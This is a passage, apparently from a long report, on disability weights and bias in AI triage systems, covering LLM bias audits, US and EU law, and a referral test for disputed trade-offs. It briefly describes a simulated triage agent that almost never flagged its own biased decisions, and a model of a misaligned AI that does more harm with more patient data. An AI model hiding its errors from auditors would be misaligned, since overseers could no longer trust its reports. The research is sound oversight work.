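Hiding the patient's name, gender and age cut Gemini's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it was asked the same question twice. But removing explicit labels may not be enough, because *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that indirect clues in a patient's description can also shift the severity score. When asked to reason step by step, all five of Young and Matthews's models agreed less with the hospital's own triage, and four changed their answers more often between the paired versions.

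*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on children's cases. The researchers added one line about a detail such as insurance, housing or the need for an interpreter, and told the models to ignore such details. A small Qwen model still changed its answer 16.0% of the time, which fell to 5.3% after the researchers trained it on triage cases. Larger models and models built for medicine did not consistently change their answers less often.

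*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no racial or sex disparities in the models it covers. However, in one of its tests, four models answered questions about only six cases, so that test could easily have missed a small difference.

Dividing the decision among several *agents*, separate copies of a model with different jobs, did not clearly reduce bias in one simulation. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a hospital with too few beds, using GPT-4o-mini. In one version, a single agent assessed patients, allocated beds and checked its own work. In the other, nine agents shared these jobs. The patients came in pairs that differed only in nationality, religion, body type or a clue such as their brand of phone. The two patients in a pair got different outcomes 6.9% of the time with one agent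 and 6.1% with nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The separate auditors were still useful, because the single agent almost never flagged its own decisions. When the auditors had time to review every case, 18.4% of the biased outcomes went undetected. With only one review per round, 43.8% went undetected, mainly because many cases never reached an auditor. Sending the riskiest decisions to the auditors first raised the share they reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7%.

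### Changing only the disability

Audits that change only a patient's disability are rare. Aljohani and colleagues varied psychiatric history but not physical disability. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* varied race, sex and barriers to care. A review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describes one study that included disability. That study tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

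Other disability audits test models on different tasks. *AccessEval* (2025) measures bias in the quality of models' answers. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) checked accessibility advice from 17 models and found that it often covered vision, hearing and mobility but neglected speech and developmental disabilities. Neither result shows which patients the models would give a ventilator.

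*Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* (2026), a study of physicians, links negative attitudes towards disabled people to the use of non-medical considerations in ranking patients. Language models could have learned the same bias from human writing.

Hiding a patient's disability from a model could be dangerous, even though hiding gender worked in Gemini. If the record left out Jun's cerebral palsy, Jun, who has never spoken, would look like a patient with a new brain injury. A model needs this information and has to interpret it correctly.

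A good test would therefore use several versions of each patient's record:

- one that doesn't mention a disability
- one with a stable disability that doesn't affect the patient's chance of survival
- one with an irrelevant detail of the same length, to show how often any extra sentence changes the answer
- one with a disability that does lower the chance of survival, where a lower rank might reflect an accurate forecast

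The researchers would need to try several disabilities and wordings, repeat each question, and count moves up and down the ranking separately. They would also need many patients to distinguish a real effect from chance. If a stable disability lowered the priority of 6% of patients and raised it for 3%, a test with 1,000 patients would show 60 moves down and 30 up, which is unlikely to be chance. A test with 100 patients would show six moves down and three up, which could easily be chance. Combining disability with age or race would also be worthwhile, because *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026) found stronger preferences when people in a dilemma had more than one such attribute.

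A separate test could measure the weight a model gives to becoming disabled. Researchers would offer it two operations, one with a 1% risk of death and one with a risk of paraplegia, and raise the risk of paraplegia until the model switched to the first operation. They should repeat this for a patient asking for advice, a doctor and a health ministry, because the setting matters so much. A model that ranks Jun fairly could still do badly on this test. If it switched at 1.2%, for example, its implied weight for paraplegia would be 0.83, and it would steer patients towards a risk of death to avoid a disability that many people live with happily.

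## What does the law allow?

Laws in the United States and the European Union restrict how certain organisations can use disability weights in certain decisions, but they do not ban the weights themselves. A weight that researchers may lawfully publish in a burden-of-disease study can therefore be unlawful in a program that ranks patients for a ventilator.

### What Medicare may not do

The best-known American restriction on QALYs is section 1182 of the Social Security Act, which Congress added through the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Social Security Administration publishes the text as *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*. The section bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds comparisons of medical treatments, from developing or using a cost-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended.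 It also bars the federal health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare covers or pays. Both bans extend to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of a disability.

Because the bans concern thresholds, PCORI can still fund studies of patients' quality of life, and ICER can still publish costs per QALY. Section 1182 doesn't apply to hospitals or private insurers.

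Another clause limits how Medicare uses PCORI's research. The secretary may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's, but may compare how well different treatments extend that person's life. If one drug would give paraplegic patients five more years and another would give them three, Medicare may prefer the first because it adds more years, but it may not multiply the five years by a utility of 0.6 and treat them as worth only three years of a non-disabled person's life.

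Section 1182 also protects the choice between a risk of death and a risk of paraplegia. Medicare may not use the research to prevent, or try to discourage, patients from choosing a treatment according to how they weigh a longer life against the risk of disability. One patient can take the 1% risk of death and another the 4% risk of paraplegia. Medicare may still set different charges for the two treatments for reasons such as cost.

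The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets the secretary negotiate the prices of some Medicare drugs. Its clause on disabled people's lives, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, is almost identical to the one in section 1182, but it isn't limited to PCORI's research. If Medicare negotiated the price of a drug like the imaginary one that only delays death in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the secretary could not count each added year as 0.18 of a year. The clause doesn't stop the secretary from giving a drug credit for improving disabled people's health.

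Some members of Congress want a wider ban. The Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act would have stopped all federal health programmes, and federally funded state programmes such as Medicaid, from using QALYs in payment decisions. The House of Representatives narrowly passed the bill in February 2024, but it lapsed because the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

### The 2024 rule on disability discrimination

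In May 2024 the federal health department, HHS, issued a rule that already does part of what that bill proposed. It implements section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule covers organisations that HHS funds, including most hospitals, state Medicaid agencies and many insurers.

Its provision on value assessment, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, says that a recipient of funds may not deny disabled people care, or give them an unequal opportunity to receive it, by using any method that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The ban also covers methods used through a contract or licence, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying the software from someone else.

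The provision doesn't name any particular measure. For the two heart patients, Rosa and Omar, QALYs discount Omar's ten added years to 6, and the simplified GRACE score discounts them to 7.7. A hospital that used either measure to choose between them would probably break the rule. The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) and health years in total give both patients the same score, so they seem to be allowed. Multiplying Omar's QALYs by an equity weight would comply only if the weight was large enough to close the gap.

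The ban covers only discounts on life extension. An insurer may use QALYs to compare two treatments for arthritis pain if neither affects how long patients live, although the rule's general ban on discrimination still applies.

The rule's provision on medical treatment is broader and explicitly covers the allocation and withdrawal of care. A hospital may not refuse or limit treatment because of stereotypes or because it believes that a disabled patient will burden others or that a disabled person's life has less value. If a disabled patient needs treatment for a separate condition, the hospital must offer what it would offer a similar patient without the disability. Doctors may still refuse a treatment if they reasonably judge, based on current medical evidence, that it is inappropriate for that patient.

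In HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), the department explains how this applies to scarce treatment:

- A hospital generally can't exclude everyone with a diagnosis such as Down syndrome from ventilators, because ventilators don't fail for everyone who has it.
- It may not give disabled patients lower priority in a crisis because they are likely to die sooner in the long term.
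- Giving them lower priority because they would use more resources can be discrimination.
- The hospital may have to adjust a score such as SOFA when a disability distorts it, or allow a disabled patient a longer trial on a ventilator to see whether it is working.

These positions closely resemble those in Tennessee's 2020 agreement with the department's civil rights office, but a federal regulation now supports them. The explanation isn't part of the regulation, and much of it says only that a practice "may" or "can" break the rule.

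HHS is less clear about transplants. It says that the rule covers every stage, from referral to ranking, and that a hospital must consider the help a patient would have after surgery. In a 2019 case, a medical centre that had refused to assess an autistic person for a heart transplant, partly because it expected problems with aftercare, agreed to reconsider. But HHS's main argument against considering long-term survival is that a crisis is temporary, so a patient's prospects years later have little relevance. The shortage of hearts is permanent, so a surgeon has a better reason to ask how long a transplant will help. A formula that maximises years of life could still disadvantage people whose disability shortens their lives, and HHS doesn't say whether that is acceptable.

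### What changed in 2026

Several states, led by Texas, challenged the 2024 rule in a case now called *Texas v. Kennedy*. The dispute was mainly about the rule's requirement to serve disabled people in the community, where appropriate, rather than in institutions. On 23 September 2026, a federal court in Texas struck out the community integration provisions at the joint request of the states and the Justice Department. The removed sections listed in LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) do not include the provisions on value assessment and medical treatment. Before the ruling, the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026) had said that the proposed order would leave the rest of the rule unchanged. The American Association of People with Disabilities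 (AAPD, 2026) adds that the order applies in every state and that the case is closed.

On 30 October, HHS issued another final rule, saying that gender dysphoria "not resulting from physical impairments" is not a disability under section 504. The disability rights group DREDF (2026) condemned the rule and argued that an agency can't change the statute by issuing a rule. HHS (2025) had proposed the change the previous December, as a revision to a different section of the regulation, on what counts as a disability. The change affects who can rely on the protections but not the ban on discounting disabled people's added years.

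Both provisions therefore appear to remain in force in late 2026. HHS may not enforce them actively, though, since the government chose not to defend another part of the same rule.

### Software that supports clinical decisions

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans several kinds of discrimination, including disability discrimination, in federally funded health programmes. Its regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has a section on *patient care decision support tools*. The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, such as a language model or a paper scoring sheet. The regulation applies to organisations that receive funding from the Department of Health and Human Services, the department itself, and the insurance exchanges set up under the act.

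These organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure disability, race, sex, age or national origin, and then to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. This duty clearly covers a program with a box for "paraplegia". It is less clear whether it covers a program that records only a patient's ability to speak, but the general ban on discrimination applies to both.

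The duty doesn't require a hospital to publish its findings or show that a tool is equally accurate for disabled patients. A developer outside the covered groups has no duties under this section, so it may sell a triage model and leave the hospital to discover the model's faults.

A federal court struck out the regulation's gender-identity provisions on 22 October 2025. PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* (2026) reports that other parts remain in force, and IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes the ruling as one about the definition of sex discrimination. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the ruling affected clinical software. The section on decision tools was still in the federal code in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that it remains in force, because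 the code still contained gender-identity wording too.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union regulates the software more directly. Its AI Act of 2024 lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among the *high-risk* uses of AI. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also tell users how accurate the system is. For most uses on the list, including triage, developers can assess their own compliance, but software that is also a medical device may need an outside assessment.

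Hospitals must also assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell patients when it helps make decisions about them. Public hospitals must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A patient seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

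The act doesn't specify what a triage system should maximise. A developer could document a disability weight of 0.4, test the program thoroughly and meet all the technical requirements. The fundamental-rights assessment should expose the problem, but a legal objection to the weight would have to rest on other law, such as a national ban on discrimination or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

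Some systems fall outside these rules. The act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a program that adds up SOFA points may not count, although the American rule on clinical tools would cover it. Automated cars come mainly under separate vehicle-safety laws, and the act exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as battlefield triage. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't count as a triage system just because a doctor could ask it to rank patients, but a hospital that turned one into a triage system would take on the developer's duties.

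### The UN Convention

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. It binds the EU and the states that have ratified it, including Germany and the UK. The United States signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it.

Article 25 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to prevent the "discriminatory denial of health care" on the basis of disability, and article 10 requires them to protect disabled people's right to life on an equal basis with others. The Convention defines discrimination by purpose or effect, so a rule can discriminate without mentioning disability. States must also act against discrimination by private organisations, although it doesn't bind a hospital or software company directly.

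The Convention doesn't mention QALYs, and lawyers can disagree about whether a health agency breaches it by using average utilities for a whole group of patients. A program that puts Omar behind Rosa because he is paralysed is much harder to reconcile with the Convention.

The table shows which use of weights each rule restricts. None of the rules prevents researchers from using weights to measure a population's health.

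| Rule | Whom it binds | Choosing between treatments | Choosing between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1182 | PCORI and the health secretary | Yes, for Medicare | No |
| Medicare negotiation clause | The health secretary | Yes, for drug prices | No |
| Section 504 rule | Organisations with HHS funding | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1557 rule on tools | Organisations with HHS funding, HHS and the exchanges | Yes, in clinical decisions | Yes, in clinical decisions |
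| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI | Sometimes, through required procedures | Yes for emergency triage, through required procedures |
| UN Convention | States that ratified it and the EU | Yes, if discriminatory | Yes, if discriminatory |

### A program that uses a disability weight

An American hospital might use software that ranks heart transplant patients by QALYs. Because Omar is disabled, the software would discount the years a transplant would add to his life and rank him behind Rosa. If the hospital used that ranking to give him a worse chance of a heart, it would be doing almost exactly what the section 504 rule forbids. It would also be discriminating through a clinical tool under section 1557, even if a doctor approved the ranking. Section 1182 would not apply, because the hospital is neither PCORI nor the health secretary.

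The same utility could be lawful in another program. Suppose software tells a patient that one operation carries a 1% risk of death and another a 4% risk of paraplegia, shows how different weights change the comparison, and lets the patient choose. Nobody loses access to treatment, and the section 504 rule specifically allows doctors to inform disabled patients about the implications of different treatments.

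### A program that predicts survival

The second system has no disability weight. It gives ventilators to the patients who are most likely to survive, but its predictions are lower for some disabled people. Take Maya, Tom and Jun again, with two ventilators between them and these invented figures:

| Patient | Predicted chance of leaving hospital alive | The same, corrected for Jun's speech | Chance of being alive in five years |
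|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, previously healthy | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Tom, chronic lung disease | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Jun, cerebral palsy | 55% | 65% | 60% |

If the program uses the first column, Jun goes without a ventilator because the program counts his lifelong inability to speak as a sign of acute illness. HHS gives almost the same example, and the hospital would probably have to correct his score. With the correction, Tom gets one ventilator, and Maya and Jun have an equal claim to the other.

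If the hospital instead trained the program to predict survival after five years, Tom would go without. He has the best chance of surviving his current illness and would lose his place only because of his lung disease, which counts as a disability if it substantially limits his breathing. HHS's explanation rules this out in a crisis. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court also accepted short-term survival as a criterion, but not long-term survival. So whether the program is legal can depend on how far ahead its developers trained it to predict survival.

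The hardest case is a disability that makes the present illness more dangerous. Suppose a muscle disease lowers a patient's chance of leaving hospital alive to 50%. HHS says that giving disabled people lower priority can be unlawful if the disability doesn't affect short-term mortality, which suggests that a hospital may consider the 50%. But HHS also says that a disability shouldn't decide who gets scarce treatment for a separate condition unless it would *prevent* the treatment from working or the patient from surviving until about the time of discharge. A disability that leaves a 50% chance of survival falls far short of that standard. On this stricter reading, the hospital could exclude patients who have no real chance but could not use the disability to rank the rest. This is close to what the Deutscher Behindertenrat wants in Germany.

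American case law gives the hospital some support. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court let Tennessee cut Medicaid's hospital coverage from 20 days a year to 14, although disabled patients were more likely to need longer stays. The court assumed that section 504 covers some unintentional harm but refused to treat every unequal effect as discrimination. A hospital therefore has a reasonable defence if its short-term predictions are accurate, but a much weaker one if it never checked their accuracy for disabled patients.

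The EU's AI Act would require this program's developer to look for such errors once the requirements apply. Under strict conditions, the act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as disability records, to detect and correct bias. That could help fill the gaps in hospital records on disability.

American rules do much less to stop a program from giving disability too little weight. None of the rules described here clearly forbids a treatment program that rewards only survival and so gives no weight to the loss of a leg. They protect disabled people from having their added years discounted, but they don't require a program to count the harm of becoming disabled. The UN Convention comes closer, because article 25 also requires states to provide services that "minimize and prevent further disabilities". It doesn't specify how much preventing a disability should count against preventing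 a death.

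## Should outcome weights be built into deployed systems?

Even where the law permits a disability weight, someone has to decide whether a program should use one. Five answers deserve serious attention, and they conflict partly because each suits a different kind of decision.

### Use weights, and publish them

A designer who refuses to choose a weight may still build one in. A rule that only minimises deaths, for example, gives paraplegia a weight of 0. If every rule implies some weight, designers may as well choose a defensible one and publish it so that others can challenge it. Critics could challenge Oregon's Medicaid ranking and the first burden-of-disease weights because both were in writing. Openness is also popular. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, at least eight in ten US adults wanted health providers to tell them about any use of AI that can directly affect their care.

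But some rules don't imply a weight. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to decide whether Rosa or Omar gets a heart that would give either of them ten more years. An observer might infer that the hospital values ten years with paralysis as much as ten years without it. Now suppose Rosa would gain 11 years and the hospital still tosses the coin. If a coin toss meant that the two outcomes were equally valuable, 11 years for Rosa would be worth no more than ten. The hospital more likely thinks that Rosa and Omar have an equal claim to be saved, which no weight for paralysis can express.

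The argument that weights are unavoidable therefore holds for a program that always picks the option with the least expected harm, such as a car's planner, but not for a lottery or a surgeon who lets each patient choose.

Publishing a weight doesn't mean people can challenge it. Researchers were still asking for more transparency about Britain's liver score in 2023, five years after the scheme began.

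### Use weights only before anyone knows who will be hurt

Another answer is to allow weights in policies and designs but not in decisions about particular people. When a regulator considers requiring stronger truck cabs, each road user can treat the rule as a gamble that improves their own prospects. Ordinary driving is similar. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an argument by Nyholm and Smids that a sudden choice between known victims is a poor model of driving, because a car continuously manages uncertain risks. A manufacturer must decide how much room its cars leave for cyclists, and weights let it compare the deaths and injuries expected at each distance.

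People can be anonymous without sharing a risk equally. A braking system might reduce total deaths and injuries but detect wheelchair users later than other pedestrians. Nobody could predict which wheelchair users the cars would hit, but every wheelchair user would know that the system made them less safe, so they would have no reason to accept it as a good gamble. People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy are in a similar position when an agency decides whether to pay for a drug. Designers who rely on anonymity should at least check how the risk changes for each group.

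### Don't use weights to choose between people

Harris's objection to QALYs implies a stricter rule. When people compete for the same treatment, a program may compare their chances of survival, give them equal chances or hold a lottery, but it may not compare how healthy they would be afterwards. Each of them could lose their life, and ranking someone lower because of an existing disability would also insult them.

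In a survey on liver allocation in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, 92.9% of respondents would give priority to patients with a better predicted chance of survival, while only 21.2% would use a prediction of how much the patient would contribute to society. This is evidence against ranking people by their usefulness, but it doesn't show what the respondents would think about Omar.

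This answer is hardest to defend when one patient would survive but never regain consciousness and the other would recover. Few people would toss a coin between them. Supporters can reply that a program may exclude outcomes that bring the patient no benefit at all, without ranking the outcomes above that floor. Rosa, Omar and Jun are all well above it. But someone has to set the floor, and after a severe brain injury doctors often can't tell how much awareness will return. Equal chances can also lead to many more deaths, as in the earlier example, where ranking saved about 90 people and coin tosses saved about 55.

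### Let patients set weights for their own care

A patient with 40 years left might have to choose between operation A, with a 1% risk of death, and operation B, with a 4% risk of paraplegia. If the patient gives paraplegia a weight of 0.1, B is better, because its expected loss is 0.04 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.16 years, against 0.4 years for A. If the weight is 0.5, B's expected loss is 0.8 years, so A is better. A program that used the Dutch weight of 0.299 for everyone would recommend A, which is the wrong operation for a patient whose weight is 0.1. Since the patient bears all the risk, there seems to be little reason to use strangers' survey answers instead of the patient's own weight.

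However, patients may not know how much weight they would give paraplegia. People who have never lived with it tend to overlook the parts of life it would leave unchanged, and the same person can give very different answers to a standard gamble and a time trade-off. Software could show patients accounts from people with paraplegia, including some who are recently injured or doing badly, and then ask for the trade-off in two ways. If the answers imply weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the program should explain that they favour different operations. Averaging them to 0.3 would select operation A and hide the patient's uncertainty.

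This answer doesn't work for allocating scarce organs, because patients could move up the waiting list by overstating how much they would gain. It also doesn't work for a baby or an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows.

### Leave the comparison to accountable people

Many people value the flexibility of human decision-makers. A doctor can discover that a patient failed to answer questions because of a broken hearing aid, and a family can ask that doctor to explain a decision. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about human and automated decisions in one of four settings: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four, giving reasons such as context and factors that can't be quantified.

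*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that a person should be willing to delegate *every* decision to an AI only if its values almost match their own. It can still make sense to delegate some decisions, particularly those where the difference in values wouldn't change the choice.

The best objection is that doctors have implicit weights too, which are harder to inspect than a program's. The trauma staff surveyed in 1994 were badly wrong about how survivors of spinal cord injury would feel about their lives. Requiring human approval can also put the blame on someone with little control. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) asked UK adults whom they would hold most responsible if AI helped a professional to read a scan and a problem went unnoticed. Of those asked, 34% chose the professional and 6% chose the company that developed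 the AI.

### Are accidental weights as bad as chosen ones?

A patient who loses a leg is just as badly off whether the system's designers forgot about amputation or decided to ignore it. But the designers' conduct can differ, because deciding that a disabled person's added years count for less is an insulting judgement, while leaving out an outcome may be an honest mistake.

On the other hand, if a system's weights arise by accident, nobody has to defend them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that software running military simulations should weight ethical measures by how much they vary. For instance, if casualties are high in every scenario, they get less weight because they do little to separate the options. Akay and colleagues assume that a commander has already built the importance of each measure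 into its scale. Otherwise, the weight would reflect how well casualties separate the options rather than how much they matter. If a planner later found an option that avoided most casualties, it might give that option too little credit.

Ignorance stops being an excuse once someone finds the problem. If an audit shows that a triage program ranks people lower because they can't speak, a hospital that keeps using it unchanged has chosen that result. The designers' intentions affect how much we should blame them for the original error, but have little effect on whether they must fix it.

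### Copying one weight into every hospital

Suppose 100,000 patients a year face the choice between A and B. About 1,000 die if they all have A, and about 4,000 become paralysed if they all have B. If doctors disagree and half the patients have each operation, about 500 die and 2,000 become paralysed. If every hospital used the same program, revising the weight from 0.24 to 0.26 would replace 4,000 cases of paraplegia with 1,000 deaths.

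Disagreement among doctors helps prevent them from all making the same mistake at once, which matters most to patients who could go elsewhere. It doesn't make the average decision better. If each of five hospitals has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing Jun a treatment and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same program, the chance is 20%. Doctors at different hospitals share training and prejudices, so their mistakes are partly linked, but identical copies of a program make the same mistakes when given the same record.

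Varied judgement is also unfair, because a patient's fate can depend on who is on duty. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation hoped AI would be more impartial than they were. A few worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with dependants because they had children themselves. A single program is also easier to correct, because one fix applies to every hospital using it.

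Whether uniformity is worse therefore depends on whether anyone is checking for errors and whether patients can appeal to a reviewer who does more than rerun the same program.

### Removing disability from the inputs

Deleting a "disability" field may not stop a program from using disability in its decisions, because other data can serve as a *proxy*, a stand-in that reveals much the same thing. Suppose 5% of patients use a wheelchair, and hospital records show a booking for adapted transport for 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 wheelchair users and 19 other people would have a booking, so a patient with a booking would have a 68% chance of being a wheelchair user. Prescriptions, home addresses and the length of past appointments could make the prediction more accurate. If doctors gave wheelchair users less treatment in the past, a program trained on the doctors'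 decisions could learn to do the same from the transport bookings.

Removing all the proxies would also remove useful medical information. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model this problem for a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares the designer's aims. More information about patients lets a well-aligned AI help them more, but it also lets a misaligned one do more harm. Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, without distinguishing among the remaining patients.

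This gives some support to recording a rare disability that makes treatment more urgent. It is less helpful for Jun, whose stable condition the program wrongly treats as new. Entering the cerebral palsy helps only if the program can reliably correct the score. Hospitals also need disability records for audits, because they can't compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled patients without knowing who is disabled. A hospital could withhold those records from the ranking program but give them to its auditors, who could then test for proxies directly.

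### What people want from AI in life-and-death decisions

Most recent surveys have asked whether humans or AI should decide. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let an unsupervised AI make decisions about parole, loans, who gets a medical procedure first and similar matters. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement. The sample wasn't random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted in February, 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

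People object much more to AI that ranks patients than to AI that diagnoses them. In 2022 and 2023, Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 198 patients at a hospital in Aachen, most of whom answered questions about specific uses. While 87.2% supported AI in diagnosis, only 28.2% accepted it in triage and 17.3% in selecting which patients to treat. In a larger Swiss study from the same years, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people before the launch of ChatGPT and 1,488 after it, in samples chosen to represent the population. Only about 3% found it acceptable for AI to decide without oversight whether to stop a patient's therapy. Across seven kinds of decision, the share who wanted no AI involvement rose from 18% before the launch to 26%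 after it.

Other results show less opposition. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate a random selection from 100 uses of AI, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Emergency triage averaged 3.75, just below the neutral score of 4. A car with nobody on board averaged 3.43, and decisions about launching nuclear weapons averaged 1.31. The triage question didn't specify whether a person would check the result, which may explain why the answers were milder than in the Rutgers survey.

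Confidence in doctors also has limits. In March 2026, King's College London asked 2,093 UK adults whether they would trust a doctor or AI more to set the order of treatment in an emergency department. Among those asked simply about "a doctor", 65% trusted the doctor more and 10% the AI. In a separate group, who were told that the doctor was at the end of a long and busy shift, the figures were 50% and 16%. Across the whole sample, 36% said a professional must always review AI decisions about their care, while 23% would do without a review once AI had proved as accurate as professionals.

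People also care how an AI reasons. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate systems. For allocating medical resources, most preferred a system designed to reason like a thoughtful, informed person. More than half rated the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable for kidney allocation and automated cars.

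These surveys support human oversight, but they don't show how much weight paraplegia should have. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) had 1,998 people make triage choices between patients and rate the fairness of different procedures. A similar study could address both questions by varying the risk of disability and asking who should set the trade-off.

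### A test for when the weight matters

A hospital doesn't need to settle the value of paraplegia for every decision. In many cases all the plausible weights favour the same option, and a program can find the cases where they don't:

1. Before looking at any cases, choose several published sets of weights and note the lowest and highest plausible values, including their uncertainty.
2. Calculate the expected loss from each option under every set.
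3. Find the *flip point*, the weight at which the better option changes.
4. If the flip point is outside the disputed range, let the program make a recommendation. If it is inside, refer the decision to a person.

For A and B, the flip point is 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25. The 2013 Global Burden of Disease weight for paraplegia and the Dutch, Japanese and patient-reported weights all lie between 0.296 and 0.388. A is the better choice under all four, so a program that compared only these figures would find no disagreement. But the uncertainty interval for the 2013 weight, 0.198 to 0.414, includes the flip point, so the program should refer this decision to the patient, helped by a doctor.

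The table shows what happens if the risk of death under A stays at 1% and the risk of paraplegia under B changes.

| Risk of paraplegia | Flip point | Position in the range 0.198–0.414 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | Above | Recommend B |
| 4% | 0.25 | Inside | Refer |
| 6% | 0.17 | Below | Recommend A |

With this range, the program refers cases in which the risk of paraplegia is between about 2.4% and 5.1%. Adding the 1996 weight of 0.725 and the 2010 weight of 0.047 would widen that to between about 1.4% and 21%. Both have good reasons for exclusion, since ten experts produced the 1996 weight and the 2010 weight came from a description that omitted incontinence. But a hospital could also exclude a set of weights to save its staff time, so it should publish its reasons for each exclusion.

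The risks are uncertain too. At a 6% risk of paraplegia, the program recommends A. But if the risk of death could be from 0.7% to 1.3%, the flip point could be from 0.12 to 0.22, which overlaps the disputed range, so the program should refer this case as well.

Hospitals can test the procedure on old cases by leaving out one set of weights and counting how many unreferred decisions those weights would have reversed. A program that relied only on the 2010 weight would have recommended B at any risk of paraplegia up to 21%. The 2013 weight would have reversed those recommendations wherever the risk was above 3.4%. Such a result would show that the original range was far too narrow.

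Running one decision under different values is already technically possible. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a triage tool whose operator can change the values that a language model applies. In one example, under a setting that stressed moral desert, the model ranked a person who had tried to stop a thief ahead of the thief for treatment. The flip-point test would instead use such settings to show a reviewer where they lead to different decisions.

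The test is unsuitable for choosing between people. Every set of weights rates Omar's health below Rosa's, so Rosa would come first for the heart under all of them, and the program would not refer the case. But people can agree that paralysis takes away some health and still disagree about whether it should lower Omar's priority. The test would also miss a dispute about whether many small injuries can outweigh a death. It works best for decisions about one patient's care, or about a risk that everyone in a group shares.

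### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a hospital makes 200 such decisions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing all of them would take more than 33 hours of staff time. If the test refers 30 for review, one person could review them in five hours.

Even with enough time, a reviewer may just approve whatever the program suggests. Hospitals could reduce this risk by showing the expected results of both options without a recommendation. They could also add a few practice cases with deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers miss most of them, human oversight is not an effective check on the program.

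An automated car can't ask anyone in the half-second before a crash, so its developers have to run the test on simulated crashes beforehand and have people choose a default for the disputed ones. Akay and colleagues similarly have people approve the ethical measures before a simulation and choose from a few options after it, because nobody could judge every choice in between. Developers should publish the default and review it after serious crashes. They can also make the car slow down earlier, so that it faces fewer of these choices.

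Emergency medicine needs defaults too. When a patient is unconscious, doctors can follow the patient's known wishes or, if there is time, ask the family. When two patients need the last ventilator, a hospital could give it to the one more likely to survive in the short term if the difference is large and reliable, and hold a lottery if it isn't. Staff would then apply a rule that people had debated beforehand, instead of inventing one in a few minutes.

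### What disabled people should decide

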